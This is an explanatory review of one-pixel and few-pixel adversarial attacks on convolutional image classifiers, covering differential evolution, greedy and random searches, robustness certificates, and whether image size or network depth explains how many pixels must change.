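# One-pixel and few-pixel attacks on image classifiers, and how the number of pixels needed changes with image size and network depth

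## What it means to fool a classifier by changing a few pixels

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". Most are convolutional neural networks, which learn the task from large collections of labelled photographs. A small, carefully chosen change to a picture can make these networks return a wrong label. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial image and the procedure that finds it an attack. A few-pixel attack changes only a handful of pixels. Sometimes one pixel is enough, as Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) showed in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*.

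The number of pixels an attack needs seems to depend on the image and the network. In *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) give the usual explanation that each pixel carries more weight in low-resolution images and shallow networks, so changing one does more damage. This is plausible, since one pixel is about 0.1% of a 32×32 image and 0.002% of a 224×224 one. But they offer the explanation as background, without measurements, and it groups image size with network depth, although the two can vary separately.

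### From pixels to class scores

The network receives a colour image as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue, usually rescaled to between 0 and 1. It passes these numbers through a series of layers and outputs one score per class. The label is the class with the highest score.

Most of the computation happens in convolutional layers. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies the numbers under the filter by the weights, adds the products and writes the sum into a new grid. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced the VGG networks, which mostly use 3×3 filters. With these filters, a changed pixel affects only a 3×3 patch of the grid after one layer, a 5×5 patch after two and a 7×7 patch after three.

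A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, follows each convolution and replaces every negative number with zero. At intervals, a max-pooling layer shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest number in each 2×2 block. At the end, fully connected layers take weighted sums of the remaining numbers, and the last of these layers produces the class scores. A softmax function can then turn the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as probabilities.

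Convolutions and fully connected layers only take weighted sums. As Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks*, the non-linearity comes from ReLU and max-pooling, which follow a different linear rule in each region of their input. The network is therefore piecewise linear up to the softmax, and a large enough change to one pixel can move the image into a region where a different linear function applies.

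Depth is the number of layers with learned weights, so ReLU and pooling layers do not count. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input number. Each slope is how fast a score rises or falls as that number changes slightly. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute the gradient as a hint about which pixels matter. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the network's outputs and needs one run of the network, called a query, to test each candidate image.

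### A small dataset and a large one

Nearly all the evidence comes from two collections of images. One is CIFAR-10, which, according to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, has 50,000 colour images for training and 10,000 for testing, each 32×32 pixels. Its ten classes do not overlap: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each image has 1,024 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in total.

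ImageNet is far bigger, with 14,197,122 images as of August 2014, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). In work on attacks, the name usually means the subset used for an annual competition. This subset consists of photographs from Flickr and other search engines, each with one of 1,000 labels. The 2012 edition has about 1.3 million training images, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. The photographs vary in size, and experimenters crop or rescale them before giving them to the network, typically to 224×224. That makes 50,176 pixels, 49 times as many as in a CIFAR-10 image. A pixel budget always refers to this resized input, not the original photograph.

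### The attack, defined

Suppose a network correctly gives image $x$ the label $y$, and write $f_j(x)$ for its score for class $j$. The margin is the lead of the correct class over its closest rival:

$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x)$$

An attack with pixel budget $k$ searches for an image $x'$ that differs from $x$ in at most $k$ pixels and has $m(x') < 0$. Each changed pixel may take any valid colour. This attack is untargeted, so any wrong label counts as success, whereas a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label.

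*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) calls the set of permitted images a pixel-wise $\ell_0$ ball. The $\ell_0$ distance between two images is the number of pixels at which they differ, however large the differences are. Some papers count colour values instead of pixels, so one recoloured pixel can add three to the distance.

Better-known attacks change every pixel by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$. The fast gradient sign method, for example, alters all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image. Su and colleagues summarise the hypothesis behind it as the idea that small changes to many numbers add up to a large change in the output. In a linear network with slopes $g_i$, such an attack lowers the margin by $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$, a sum with 3,072 terms on CIFAR-10 and 150,528 on a 224×224 image. In a few-pixel attack, only the terms for the $k$ changed pixels contribute, though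 the attack can push each of those pixels to the end of its range. If $k$ is fixed, a larger image only gives the attack more pixels to choose from.

Attacks that limit only the total amount of change lie between the two. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) capped how far three of these attacks could move any single colour value. In all 18 combinations of attack, ordinarily trained network and dataset, a cap of at most 32/255 was enough to preserve at least 95% of the original success, while the largest single change shrank by a median of 80%. The same total change can be concentrated in a few values or spread over many, so a network's resistance to one kind of change is poor evidence of its resistance to the other.

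### Do the effects of several pixels add up?

Suppose an image has a margin of 2.0 and three pixels that can lower it by 1.2, 0.9 and 0.5, each when set to its most damaging colour. Changing the strongest pixel leaves a margin of 0.8, so the label stays the same. Changing the two strongest leaves 2.0 − 1.2 − 0.9 = −0.1, so the label changes. Neither of the other pairs is enough, since they leave 0.3 and 0.6. If no other pixel in the image lowers the margin more than these do, the minimum pixel count is two.

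In a linear network this addition is always correct, and the best attack is easy to find. As Deng and colleagues note, one works out the most that each pixel can contribute and takes the $k$ largest contributions. For a pixel with colour values $x_c$ and margin slopes $g_c$, the largest contribution is

$$\sum_c \max\bigl(-g_c(1-x_c),\; g_c x_c\bigr)$$

The attack sets each colour value to 1 if raising it reduces the margin, and to 0 if lowering it does. For example, changing a red value with a slope of −1.0 from 0.2 to 1 reduces the margin by 0.8.

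Max-pooling can make the combined effect of several pixel changes smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the margin is 2.0 and three pixels, changed one at a time, lower it by 1.2, 0.9 and 0.5, for a sum of 2.6. Suppose also that the two strongest pixels work by raising two numbers in the same 2×2 pooling block from zero, one to 1.2 and the other to 0.9, and the margin falls by whatever the block outputs. Pooling keeps only the larger number, so changing both pixels lowers the margin by 1.2. Changing the third pixel as well leaves a margin of 0.3, so the attack fails.

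ReLU can produce the opposite result. Suppose a unit computes $\max(0, a + b - 1)$, where one pixel can raise $a$ from 0 to 0.8 and another can do the same for $b$. Either change alone leaves the output at zero, but together they raise it to 0.6. If the margin falls by 4 for each unit of output, it drops by 2.4, which flips the label if the margin started below 2.4. An attacker who tests pixels one at a time would discard both.

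Another problem is that the gradient describes tiny changes, and going from black to white is a large change for a pixel. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) gives a bound on the resulting error. If a pixel with $C$ colour channels changes by $v$, the true change in margin differs from the gradient's prediction $\langle g, v \rangle$ by at most $\lambda C/2$, where $\lambda$ measures how quickly the slopes change over that pixel's range. A predicted drop in margin is guaranteed to be real only if it exceeds $\lambda C/2$. ReLU networks are only piecewise smooth, so the bound is better at explaining failures than at predicting them.

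There is some evidence that these interactions are often mild in practice. The same paper reports measurements on 12 CIFAR-10 and 5 ImageNet networks, taken at points where a search had already changed its full quota of pixels. The effect of restoring one changed pixel and changing another in its place correlated with the sum of the effects of doing each separately, with correlations between 0.95 and 1.00. This supports adding the effects for a single swap late in a search. It is weaker evidence for adding the effects of a whole set of pixels changed from the clean image, and even with a high correlation, an occasional pair may behave like the ReLU example.

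Checking every possible change would show whether any of them fools the classifier, but there are too many to check. With 256 levels per channel, there are about 17 billion ways to recolour one pixel of a CIFAR-10 image. For five pixels in a 28×28 image, Deng and colleagues count about 2.4 × 10¹² sets of positions, not including the choice of colours. Attackers therefore have to search selectively, and they can miss changes that would fool the classifier.

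### Success rates, minimum counts and bounds

Some studies fix a budget of $k$ pixels, attack many images and report the success rate, which is the share of images whose label changed. Others look for the minimum number of pixels that must be changed to alter each image's label, and report the average or median. For a perfect attack, the success rate at budget $k$ would equal the share of images with a minimum of $k$ or less. If five images have minimums of 1, 2, 2, 5 and 9, such an attack would succeed on 20% of them at one pixel, 60% at two and 80% at five. A single success rate covers only one budget, so rates at different budgets are hard to compare.

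Counting images that the network mislabelled before the attack inflates the success rate. Su and colleagues include these images in one experiment and exclude them from another. Robust accuracy avoids this ambiguity by measuring the share of all test images that the network labels correctly both before and during the attack. If a network is right on 90% of images and an attack flips 80% of those, its robust accuracy is 18%.

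An attack can miss the smallest set of pixels that fools the classifier, so it gives only an upper bound on the minimum number needed. If changing five pixels makes the classifier mislabel an image, the minimum for that image is five or fewer, and a better attack can only lower that bound. If a five-pixel search fails, the minimum may be higher than five, or the search may have been too weak.

A lower bound on the minimum number of pixels requires a certificate, which is a proof that the margin stays positive for every image within $k$ changed pixels. The minimum is then at least $k+1$. Deng and colleagues compute a number that cannot exceed the true margin anywhere in the $\ell_0$ ball. If it is positive, no attack within the budget exists. Otherwise the result is inconclusive because the estimate may be too low, so their program splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again. In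 *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024) choose blocks of more than $k$ pixels so that every set of $k$ pixels falls inside some block, and then prove that no change confined to one block can fool the classifier. If an image has a certificate for two pixels and a successful attack at five, its minimum is three, four or five.

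The claim that larger images need more pixels means that changing a few pixels is enough to fool a classifier on small images but not on large ones. Successful attacks can establish the first part but not the second, because a low success rate on ImageNet could result from either a weak search or a resistant network.

### Two networks called VGG16

VGG16 is the usual example of a deep network that resists few-pixel attacks, but the name refers to two different networks. The original, which has 13 convolutional and 3 fully connected layers, is one of the configurations that Simonyan and Zisserman trained on ImageNet. Su and colleagues rebuilt it for CIFAR-10, keeping the stack of convolutions and shrinking the rest.

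| | Original by Simonyan and Zisserman | Version by Su and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 224×224 (50,176 pixels) | 32×32 (1,024 pixels) |
| Classes | 1,000 | 10 |
| Depth | 16 | 16 |
| Grid after the last pooling layer | 7×7 | 1×1 |
| Sizes of the fully connected layers | 4,096, 4,096, 1,000 | 2,048, 2,048, 10 |
| Learned weights | 138 million | about 20 million, counted from the layer list |
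| Training images | 1.3 million | 50,000 |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | about 75% | 85.45% |

Even the accuracies are not strictly comparable. The 75% is for validation images, with scores averaged over several rescaled copies of each image. The 85.45% is for a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with added blur, rotation and stray bad pixels.

The two networks have the same depth, so depth cannot explain a difference in the number of pixels needed to fool them. Image size might explain it, but so might the other differences listed in the table. The ImageNet network has 1,000 classes, so the correct label competes with 999 others instead of 9. Some of those classes look very similar to the correct one, which makes the margin small. That would make the ImageNet network easier to fool, the opposite of what the pixel-weight explanation predicts. Training also differed, since Simonyan and Zisserman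 used random crops, mirror images and colour shifts, any of which could change how much a network depends on single pixels.

Other comparisons change even more factors at once. Yang and colleagues report that VGG16 needed more changed pixels than their CIFAR-10 network, but they used the original ImageNet version of VGG16, and their CIFAR-10 network has an entirely different design.

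## Black-box searches: random, greedy and evolutionary

Because a black-box attacker sees only the network's outputs, the result depends heavily on which candidate images the attacker tries. The simplest method is to pick a pixel at random, give it an extreme value and see whether the label changes. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, tried this first and then replaced the random choice with a greedy search. A year later, Su and colleagues used differential evolution, which keeps many candidates and recombines them.

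### Random pixels

Before an image enters a network, software usually normalises it, shifting and scaling the colour values so that they fall on both sides of zero. The random test picks a position $(x, y)$ in the normalised image and replaces the value in each colour channel $b$ with a fixed strength $p$, keeping only the sign:

$$I'(b,x,y) = p \cdot \operatorname{sign}\bigl(I(b,x,y)\bigr)$$

With $p = 5$, a pixel with values 0.3, −1.1 and 0.8 becomes 5, −5 and 5. The attacker chooses only the position, because the signs of the original values determine the new colour. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan call a pixel critical if this change makes the network mislabel the image.

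They drew 1,000 test images from each of four datasets and kept the ones that the network labelled correctly. On each image they made half as many random picks as there are pixels, or 512 on CIFAR-10. Because picks can repeat, these cover only about 400 of the 1,024 positions. The share of picks that fool the network is an estimate of the share of critical pixels.

The test used strengths of 1, 5, 10 and 100 on two kinds of network, VGG and Network in Network (NiN), a design that puts 1×1 convolutions between its larger ones. The share of critical pixels grew with the strength. On CIFAR-10 at strength 100, almost 80% of the randomly chosen pixels were critical. Strength 1 was enough for some images, and changing one pixel switched the predicted class from automobile to truck in one case and from cat to dog in another.

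The 80% figure needs care because strength 100 is far outside the range of real colours. If normalisation gives each channel a standard deviation of one, as is common, valid values run from about −2 to 2, so 100 is about fifty times too large. The first convolution multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, so the pixel's effect on the next grid is also about fifty times too large. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan acknowledge that some of their altered images are not valid images. The minimum pixel count allows only valid colours, so successes with invalid colours do not put an upper bound on it.

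Critical pixels were rarer on MNIST (28×28 handwritten digits) and STL-10 (96×96 photographs in ten classes) than on CIFAR-10 and SVHN (32×32 photographs of house numbers). The two researchers point out that most pixels in MNIST are background. For STL-10, they suggest that a single pixel may matter less in a high-resolution image, an early form of the pixel-weight explanation. But MNIST has the smallest images of the four, so image size alone cannot explain the pattern.

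On ImageNet they changed 50 random pixels at once, or 0.1% of a 224×224 image. They also used stronger changes and tried up to 5,000 random sets per image. Stronger changes again made successful sets more common. They chose to use 50 pixels and report no ImageNet run with one pixel or ten, so the experiment cannot show that fewer pixels would fail. Some sets may even have succeeded because of a single pixel. If 1% of an image's pixels were critical by themselves, about 40% of random 50-pixel sets would contain at least one of them.

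### Greedy local search

To stay within valid colours, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan built a search that chooses its pixels more carefully. It runs in rounds:

1. Pick 10% of the pixel positions at random.
2. Change each of these pixels alone, using the sign rule above, and query the network. Rank the pixels by how far the probability of the correct class falls.
3. Take the five best pixels and multiply their original colour values by 1.5.
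4. If the label has changed, stop. Otherwise, collect the positions in squares about ten pixels wide around the five changed pixels, and go back to step 2 with those.

The trial changes in step 2 can take pixel values outside the valid range, since they serve only to rank the pixels. The changes in step 3 are lasting, so any value that would leave the range wraps around to the other end. If the range is −2 to 2, a value of 1.6 that step 3 would raise to 2.4 becomes −1.6. Once a pixel has changed, the search excludes it for the next 30 rounds. The search stops after at most 150 rounds, so it can change no more than 750 pixels.

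The ranking is a rough substitute for the gradient. On ImageNet, more than 23% of the pixels that the search changed were in the top tenth by gradient magnitude, compared with the 10% expected if pixels were chosen at random.

The table gives the average number of pixels changed in successful attacks, converted from the published percentages. The success rates are calculated from the networks' error rates before and after the attack, assuming that images already mislabelled stay mislabelled. They cover only images that the network labelled correctly before the attack. Where two numbers appear, the first is for a network with batch normalisation (extra layers that keep the values inside the network on a steady scale) and the second is for one without.

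| Dataset and image size | Network | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28×28 | NiN | 18 | 91% |
| MNIST, 28×28 | VGG | 17 | 93% |
| CIFAR-10, 32×32 | NiN | 38 / 33 | 97% / 97% |
| CIFAR-10, 32×32 | VGG | 32 / 31 | 97% / 97% |
| SVHN, 32×32 | NiN | 46 / 44 | 97% / 92% |
| SVHN, 32×32 | VGG | 56 / 42 | 80% / 87% |
| STL-10, 96×96 | NiN | 111 / 108 | 40% / 27% |
| STL-10, 96×96 | VGG | 102 / 100 | 53% / 28% |
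| ImageNet, 224×224 | VGG CNN-S | 216 | 85% |
| ImageNet, 224×224 | VGG CNN-M | 201 | 79% |
| ImageNet, 224×224 | VGG CNN-M 2048 | 206 | 83% |
| ImageNet, 224×224 | VGG, 19 layers | 276 | 48% |

Attacks on the ImageNet version of VGG had to change six to nine times as many pixels as attacks on the CIFAR-10 version, but the images were 49 times as large. The share of pixels changed therefore fell from about 3% to about 0.5%.

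The success rates follow a different order. The search fooled the networks on at most 53% of STL-10 images, but it fooled three of the four ImageNet networks on about 80% of images, even though ImageNet images have more than five times as many pixels. The ImageNet networks classified only about 41% to 54% of unaltered images correctly and had 1,000 classes to choose from, so many of their correct answers probably had small margins. The low success rate on STL-10 also distorts its pixel counts, because they are averaged only over successful attacks, which were presumably on the easier images.

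The search had to change more pixels to fool the 19-layer network than to fool the other ImageNet networks, which have eight layers, and it succeeded less often. The extra depth may have protected the network, but the 19-layer network was also more accurate, with an error rate of 46% against 58% or 59%, and a more accurate network may have larger margins.

All of these counts are probably well above the minimum. The search adds five pixels per round, so it never tries fewer than five, and it does not go back to drop pixels that turned out to be useless. It also often changes a pixel by much less than the pixel budget allows. Multiplying a value of 0.1 by 1.5 gives only 0.15, when the attacker could set the pixel to black or white. The squares in step 4 also favour small images, because five of them can cover about half of a CIFAR-10 image but only 1% of a 224×224 one. On ImageNet, the search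 therefore mostly stays close to the first useful pixels it finds.

The number of pixels needed also depends on the attacker's goal. On CIFAR-10 with NiN, pushing the correct class out of first place took 33 pixels, out of the top two 64, out of the top three 69, and out of the top four 74. *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan), the workshop version of the paper, adds targeted attacks on NiN, which succeeded on 71% of images when the target was "airplane" but on only 21% when it was "frog".

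### How the one-pixel attack works

Su and colleagues regarded the earlier random single-pixel test as too coarse to show what one pixel can do. They used differential evolution, a general method for optimising a function without its gradient. In a one-pixel attack, each candidate is a list of five numbers: the pixel's position $x, y$ and its new colour $R, G, B$. A three-pixel attack joins three such lists into a candidate of 15 numbers.

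The search starts with 400 random candidates. It spreads their positions evenly over the image and draws their colours from a bell curve centred on 128, the middle of the 0–255 range. In each generation it makes 400 new candidates, called children, one for each existing candidate. To make child $i$, it picks three existing candidates at random and combines them:

$$x_i^{\text{child}} = x_{r1} + F\,(x_{r2} - x_{r3}), \qquad F = 0.5$$

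Suppose the three candidates are (10, 14, 200, 40, 90), (16, 20, 250, 100, 30) and (12, 8, 150, 120, 70). Subtracting the third from the second gives (4, 12, 100, −20, −40), and half of that is (2, 6, 50, −10, −20). Adding this to the first candidate gives the child (12, 20, 250, 30, 70), which moves the pixel two columns across and six rows down and makes it redder.

The child is then compared with candidate $i$, which need not be one of the three that produced it, and replaces it only if the child does better. For example, if the attacker wants to lower the probability of the correct class, a child that brings it down to 0.35 replaces a candidate that leaves it at 0.62. Because each child can replace only one candidate, a strong candidate in one part of the image cannot quickly displace weaker ones elsewhere. As the candidates gather around a few good pixels, the differences between them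 shrink, so the search takes smaller steps.

The formula in the one-pixel paper has a plus sign where there should be a minus sign, which is almost certainly a misprint. As printed, it would turn the example into (24, 28, 400, 150, 140), and 400 is not a valid red value. On average, it would double every coordinate and colour in each generation, pushing the pixels off the edge of the image. The preprint of a follow-up paper, *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2018), also has the plus sign, although the surrounding text describes a difference. The journal version (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2019) has the minus sign.

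Many versions of differential evolution also use crossover, which copies some numbers from the old candidate into the child. The one-pixel attack omits this step. It uses a fitness function to choose between the child and the old candidate. For a targeted attack, this function is the probability of the target class, which the search tries to raise. For the untargeted attack on ImageNet, it is the probability of the correct class, which the search tries to lower.

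The search runs for at most 100 generations. It stops early when the target class exceeds 90% probability or, on ImageNet, when the correct class falls below 5%. The first version of the paper used 75 generations and a 99% threshold.

### One-pixel results on CIFAR-10

Su and colleagues attacked three CIFAR-10 networks: their own version of VGG16, a NiN, and an all-convolutional network (AllConv), which has no max-pooling. They used images from the original CIFAR-10 test set and from a Kaggle competition, whose set contains altered images.

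| | AllConv | NiN | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered Kaggle images | 86.94% | 87.70% | 85.45% |
| Untargeted success, Kaggle set | 68.71% | 72.85% | 63.53% |
| Untargeted success of random search, Kaggle set | 49.70% | 41.72% | 15.57% |
| Untargeted success, original test set | 22.60% | 35.20% | 31.40% |
| Targeted success, Kaggle set | 19.82% | 23.15% | 17.09% |
| Targeted success, original test set | 3.56% | 4.93% | 6.00% |

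On the Kaggle set, Su and colleagues calculated the untargeted rates from targeted attacks. They attacked each image nine times, once for each wrong class, and counted an untargeted success if any attack worked. On the original set they used both this method and a direct untargeted attack, and the choice seems to matter little. The calculated and direct rates were 22.67% and 22.60% for AllConv, 32.00% and 35.20% for NiN, and 30.33% and 31.40% for VGG16.

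Random search, which tries a random pixel and a random colour each time, is a useful baseline because it shows how much of the success comes from the images and how much from the search. It fooled AllConv on nearly half the images, so for many of them a successful change was easy to find. It fooled VGG16 on only 15.57%, while differential evolution fooled it on 63.53%. Random search alone would make VGG16 look about three times as resistant as AllConv, but with differential evolution the gap in success rates shrinks to five percentage points. In most vulnerable VGG16 images, the pixels that can flip the label are rare or work only with particular colours.

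Su and colleagues write that random search made 100 attempts per image, but also that both random search and differential evolution used 80,000 evaluations. A hundred attempts seems more likely, because with 80,000, random search would have tried about 78 colours at every pixel and probably found many more of the changes that differential evolution found. If a share $q$ of all combinations of position and colour flips the label, 100 random attempts find at least one with probability $1 - (1-q)^{100}$, which is 63% when $q$ is 1% but under 10% when $q$ is 0.1%.

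Allowing more pixels raised the success rate. The three-pixel attack fooled AllConv on 86.53% of the Kaggle images and the five-pixel attack fooled NiN on 86.34%, but these rates aren't directly comparable because the networks differ. The first version of the paper gives a cleaner comparison because it used a single AllConv network and 1,000 images. Untargeted success was 73.8% with one pixel, 82.0% with three and 87.3% with five. Targeted success rose faster, from 23.46% to 35.52% and 42.78%, perhaps because the gap in scores is usually larger for a particular target class than for the nearest class.

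These results also show that the greedy search overestimates how many pixels need to change. It changed about 33 pixels on average to fool a NiN on CIFAR-10, while differential evolution fooled a NiN with one pixel on 35% of correctly labelled images from the original test set. The two NiNs are not the same trained network, but the search method probably accounts for most of such a large difference. If the greedy search overestimates by a similar factor on ImageNet, its count of about 200 pixels per image is a poor guide to the minimum there.

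### Why the two CIFAR-10 test sets disagree

The success rates on the Kaggle set are two to three times those on the original set, though both sets contain 32×32 images from the same ten classes and were tested on nearly the same networks. Su and colleagues attribute the lower rates on the original set to the networks' higher accuracy and confidence on its less noisy images. This is plausible, because a network that is less sure of a blurred or damaged image classifies it by a smaller margin, so changing one pixel can more easily change the label. The stray bad pixels in some Kaggle images may also help, since the attack starts from an image that is already slightly corrupted.

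On the original set, the researchers attacked only images that the network labelled correctly, but on the Kaggle set they attacked all images and took the network's own prediction as the true label. An attack on a mislabelled image therefore still had to change the prediction to succeed, but this was probably easier because the network is often unsure about images that it gets wrong.

AllConv correctly classified 86.94% of the Kaggle images. If the attack changed the label of all the other 13.06%, its success rate on the correctly classified images would be roughly (68.71 − 13.06) / 86.94, or 64%, still far above the 22.60% on the original set. Misclassified images would have to make up about 60% of the sample to explain the whole gap.

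That calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the network was as accurate on the attacked images as on the scored ones. According to Dive into Deep Learning's *Image Classification (CIFAR-10) on Kaggle*, the competition's test set has 300,000 images, of which only 10,000 count towards the score. The other 290,000 are there to stop people from labelling the test set by hand. If Su and colleagues drew their images evenly from the whole set, about 29 out of 30 were unscored, and the published accuracy is weak evidence of how accurate the network was on those.

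The search may also have been weaker on the original set. The researchers reduced it to 300 candidates and 50 generations, citing the time that targeted attacks take, and argued that the attack on the Kaggle images succeeds early anyway. But their averages for the Kaggle set correspond to 31 to 50 generations per successful image, so a limit of 50 would have cut off some successes. They also removed a pooling layer from NiN and a batch normalisation layer from AllConv. The gap between the two sets therefore has several causes, and the published numbers are not enough to separate their effects.

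The order of the networks changed too. VGG16 was the hardest to fool on the Kaggle set, but AllConv was the hardest on the original set, where the attack's success rate was 8.8 points lower than on VGG16. With 500 images per network, a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. In the targeted attacks on the original set, VGG16 was the easiest of the three to fool. AllConv has only ten layers with learned weights, while VGG16 has 16, so these results don't support the idea that deeper networks need more changed pixels.

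The Kaggle results support the claim that one pixel is enough for most images, but the results on the original test set do not, because 65% to 77% of correctly labelled images kept their label after the attack.

### One pixel on ImageNet

Su and colleagues attacked AlexNet, an eight-layer network from 2012, using 150 ImageNet images resized to 227×227. Changing one pixel changed AlexNet's label for 16.04% of them, or about 24 images. With a sample this small, the rate for ImageNet as a whole could plausibly be between 10% and 22%.

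How this compares with CIFAR-10 depends on which CIFAR-10 result is used. The AlexNet rate is about a quarter of the Kaggle rates of 64% to 73%, but only 1.4 to 2.2 times lower than the 23% to 35% on the original test set. Neither comparison is a fair match. ImageNet photographs are more like the original CIFAR-10 images, because they lack the deliberate damage of the Kaggle set. But the ImageNet run followed the Kaggle procedure, with no mention of removing images the network already misclassified, and AlexNet misclassifies 43% of images.

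The search also covered much less of each ImageNet image. For lack of time, the researchers kept the same settings and number of queries as on CIFAR-10, although the images had 50 times as many pixels. The 400 starting candidates land on about a third of the positions in a CIFAR-10 image, but on less than 1% of the 51,529 positions in AlexNet's input. A full run of 40,000 queries would allow 39 tries per position on CIFAR-10, but fewer than one on ImageNet.

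How much this harms the search depends on whether the pixels near an effective one also work well. If they do, the search can move towards the effective pixel from a nearby candidate, and even a sparse search may succeed. If effective pixels are isolated, the search has to find them by chance. The evidence suggests that success depends partly on chance. Su and colleagues plotted the progress of successful attacks and found that the probability of the correct class sometimes declined smoothly and sometimes dropped abruptly from one generation to the next. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025), which compares several optimisers on one-pixel attacks against 1,000 ImageNet images, also describes the problem as having only weak structure for a search to follow.

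The same paper notes that the search is smaller if each colour value may take only $m$ levels, since an image with $C$ channels and $H \times W$ pixels then has $m^C \times H \times W$ possible one-pixel changes. With two levels, fully off and fully on, an RGB pixel has eight possible colours. A CIFAR-10 image then has 8,192 possible changes, fewer than differential evolution tried on average, so an attacker could test them all. A 224×224 image has about 400,000. Testing every change would remove chance from the comparison between image sizes, but it would miss any pixel that works only with an intermediate colour.

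The lower success rate on AlexNet therefore reflects both the network's resistance and the weakness of the search. Greater depth does not explain it, since AlexNet has half as many layers as VGG16 and fewer than AllConv.

*Pixle* (2022) presents an attack that rearranges an image's existing pixels and compares it with the attack of Su and colleagues, run with five pixels and about 5,100 iterations. Su's attack succeeded on 64.7% of CIFAR-10 images with ResNet18, an 18-layer network, and on 84.5% with the 11-layer VGG11. On TinyImageNet, whose 64×64 images are intermediate in size, it succeeded on 21.0% with the 50-layer ResNet50. This comparison has the same difficulty as before, because the image grew while the search effort stayed the same, and this time the network was deeper as well. The rearranging attack reached 99.6% on TinyImageNet by changing an average of 59 pixels, compared with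 27 and 20 on the two CIFAR-10 networks. These counts are also only upper bounds on the number of pixels needed, because the attack can only use colours already in the image.

A better optimiser might close some of the gap. Su and colleagues expected higher success from more generations, more candidates or a different method, such as the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), which uses earlier candidates to choose which directions to sample. There is little evidence on how much this helps. Zarzecki and Arabas (2026) review black-box attacks in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* and call the effect of the optimiser under-explored. Morshed and colleagues list success rates of 42–71% for differential evolution on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, about 40% for genetic algorithms on CIFAR-10 alone, and 26–50% for CMA-ES on traffic signs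 and handwritten digits. Because the datasets differ, these figures can't be used to rank the methods.

### Five pixels with a limit on strength

The one-pixel attack usually makes a glaring change. On CIFAR-10 it moved each colour channel of the pixel by 123 to 145 levels out of 255 on average. In their follow-up paper, Su and colleagues spread the change over five pixels and penalised its strength. The search minimises

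$$F = 0.25\,P_t + 0.75\,C, \qquad C = \frac{R + G + B}{256}$$

where $P_t$ is the probability of the original label and $R$, $G$ and $B$ are the amounts by which the three channels change, averaged over the altered pixels.

The weights make this a strict limit. An unaltered image that the network is certain about has $P_t = 1$ and $C = 0$, so its score is 0.25. A candidate that lowers $P_t$ to zero still scores worse if $C$ is above one third, or about 28 levels per channel, so the search would rank the unaltered image above a successful change larger than this. The measured changes on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this limit, averaging 14 to 25 levels per channel.

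On 500 CIFAR-10 images per network, the best settings gave success rates of 72.29% for AllConv, 72.30% for NiN and 61.28% for VGG16. These are close to the one-pixel rates on the Kaggle set, so changing five pixels weakly worked about as well as changing one strongly. The five-pixel attack in the first version of the one-pixel paper, which had no penalty and allowed any valid colour, reached 87.3% on AllConv.

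The follow-up also tested the settings of differential evolution. Raising the step factor $F$ from 0.1 to 0.9 increased success on AllConv by only 1.4 points, to 72.00%, and made the pixel changes about a quarter stronger. Crossover did not help, whether it copied positions or colours from the old candidate. Su and colleagues conclude that position and colour depend on each other, so a colour that works at one pixel is of little use at another. Most of the successful pixels were near the middle of the image, where the main object usually is.

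Small differences between networks mean little here, because the figure Su and colleagues report for NiN with the same settings changed from 78.24% in the preprint to 70.63% in the journal version.

On AlexNet, the five-pixel attack changed the label of 31.87% of 250 images, about twice the rate of the one-pixel attack, again using the same number of queries as on CIFAR-10. The researchers take the gap between the datasets as a sign that large images can be less vulnerable. But the successful changes on AlexNet were tiny, averaging 2.4 levels per channel. If changing five of 51,529 pixels so slightly can change the label, the network must have been almost undecided between two classes. The small influence of each pixel therefore did not protect nearly a third of these large images.

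## Pixel-by-pixel search with reachable sets

Random, greedy and evolutionary searches test one candidate at a time, so they can miss a colour that would fool the network. Yang and colleagues instead calculated the reachable set, which is every output the network can produce as one pixel's colour varies over a range. If any output in the set has a wrong label, changing that pixel is enough to fool the network. If the calculated set is complete and contains no wrong label, no colour in the range will work.

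They also used a faster, partial version of this calculation to build attacks one pixel at a time. These attacks had to change more pixels to fool the ImageNet version of VGG16 than to fool a CIFAR-10 network. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to VGG16's larger input images and deeper architecture.

### Calculating every output at once

Take one pixel and let each of its three colour values move up or down by at most ε, while the rest of the image stays the same. With red, green and blue as coordinates, the permitted colours fill a box with eight corners. The method carries this box through the network:

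1. At a convolutional or fully connected layer, it applies the layer's weighted sums to each corner. Weighted sums keep straight edges straight, so the new corners describe the whole of the new shape.
2. At a ReLU or max-pooling layer, it cuts the shape wherever the layer switches from one linear rule to another, and applies the right rule to each part.
3. After the last layer, it checks the corners of every part for a wrong label.

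Checking the corners is enough because, within each part, the correct class's lead over any one rival is a linear function, and a linear function on a shape with flat sides is lowest at a corner. So if the correct class leads at every corner of every part, it leads for every colour in the box.

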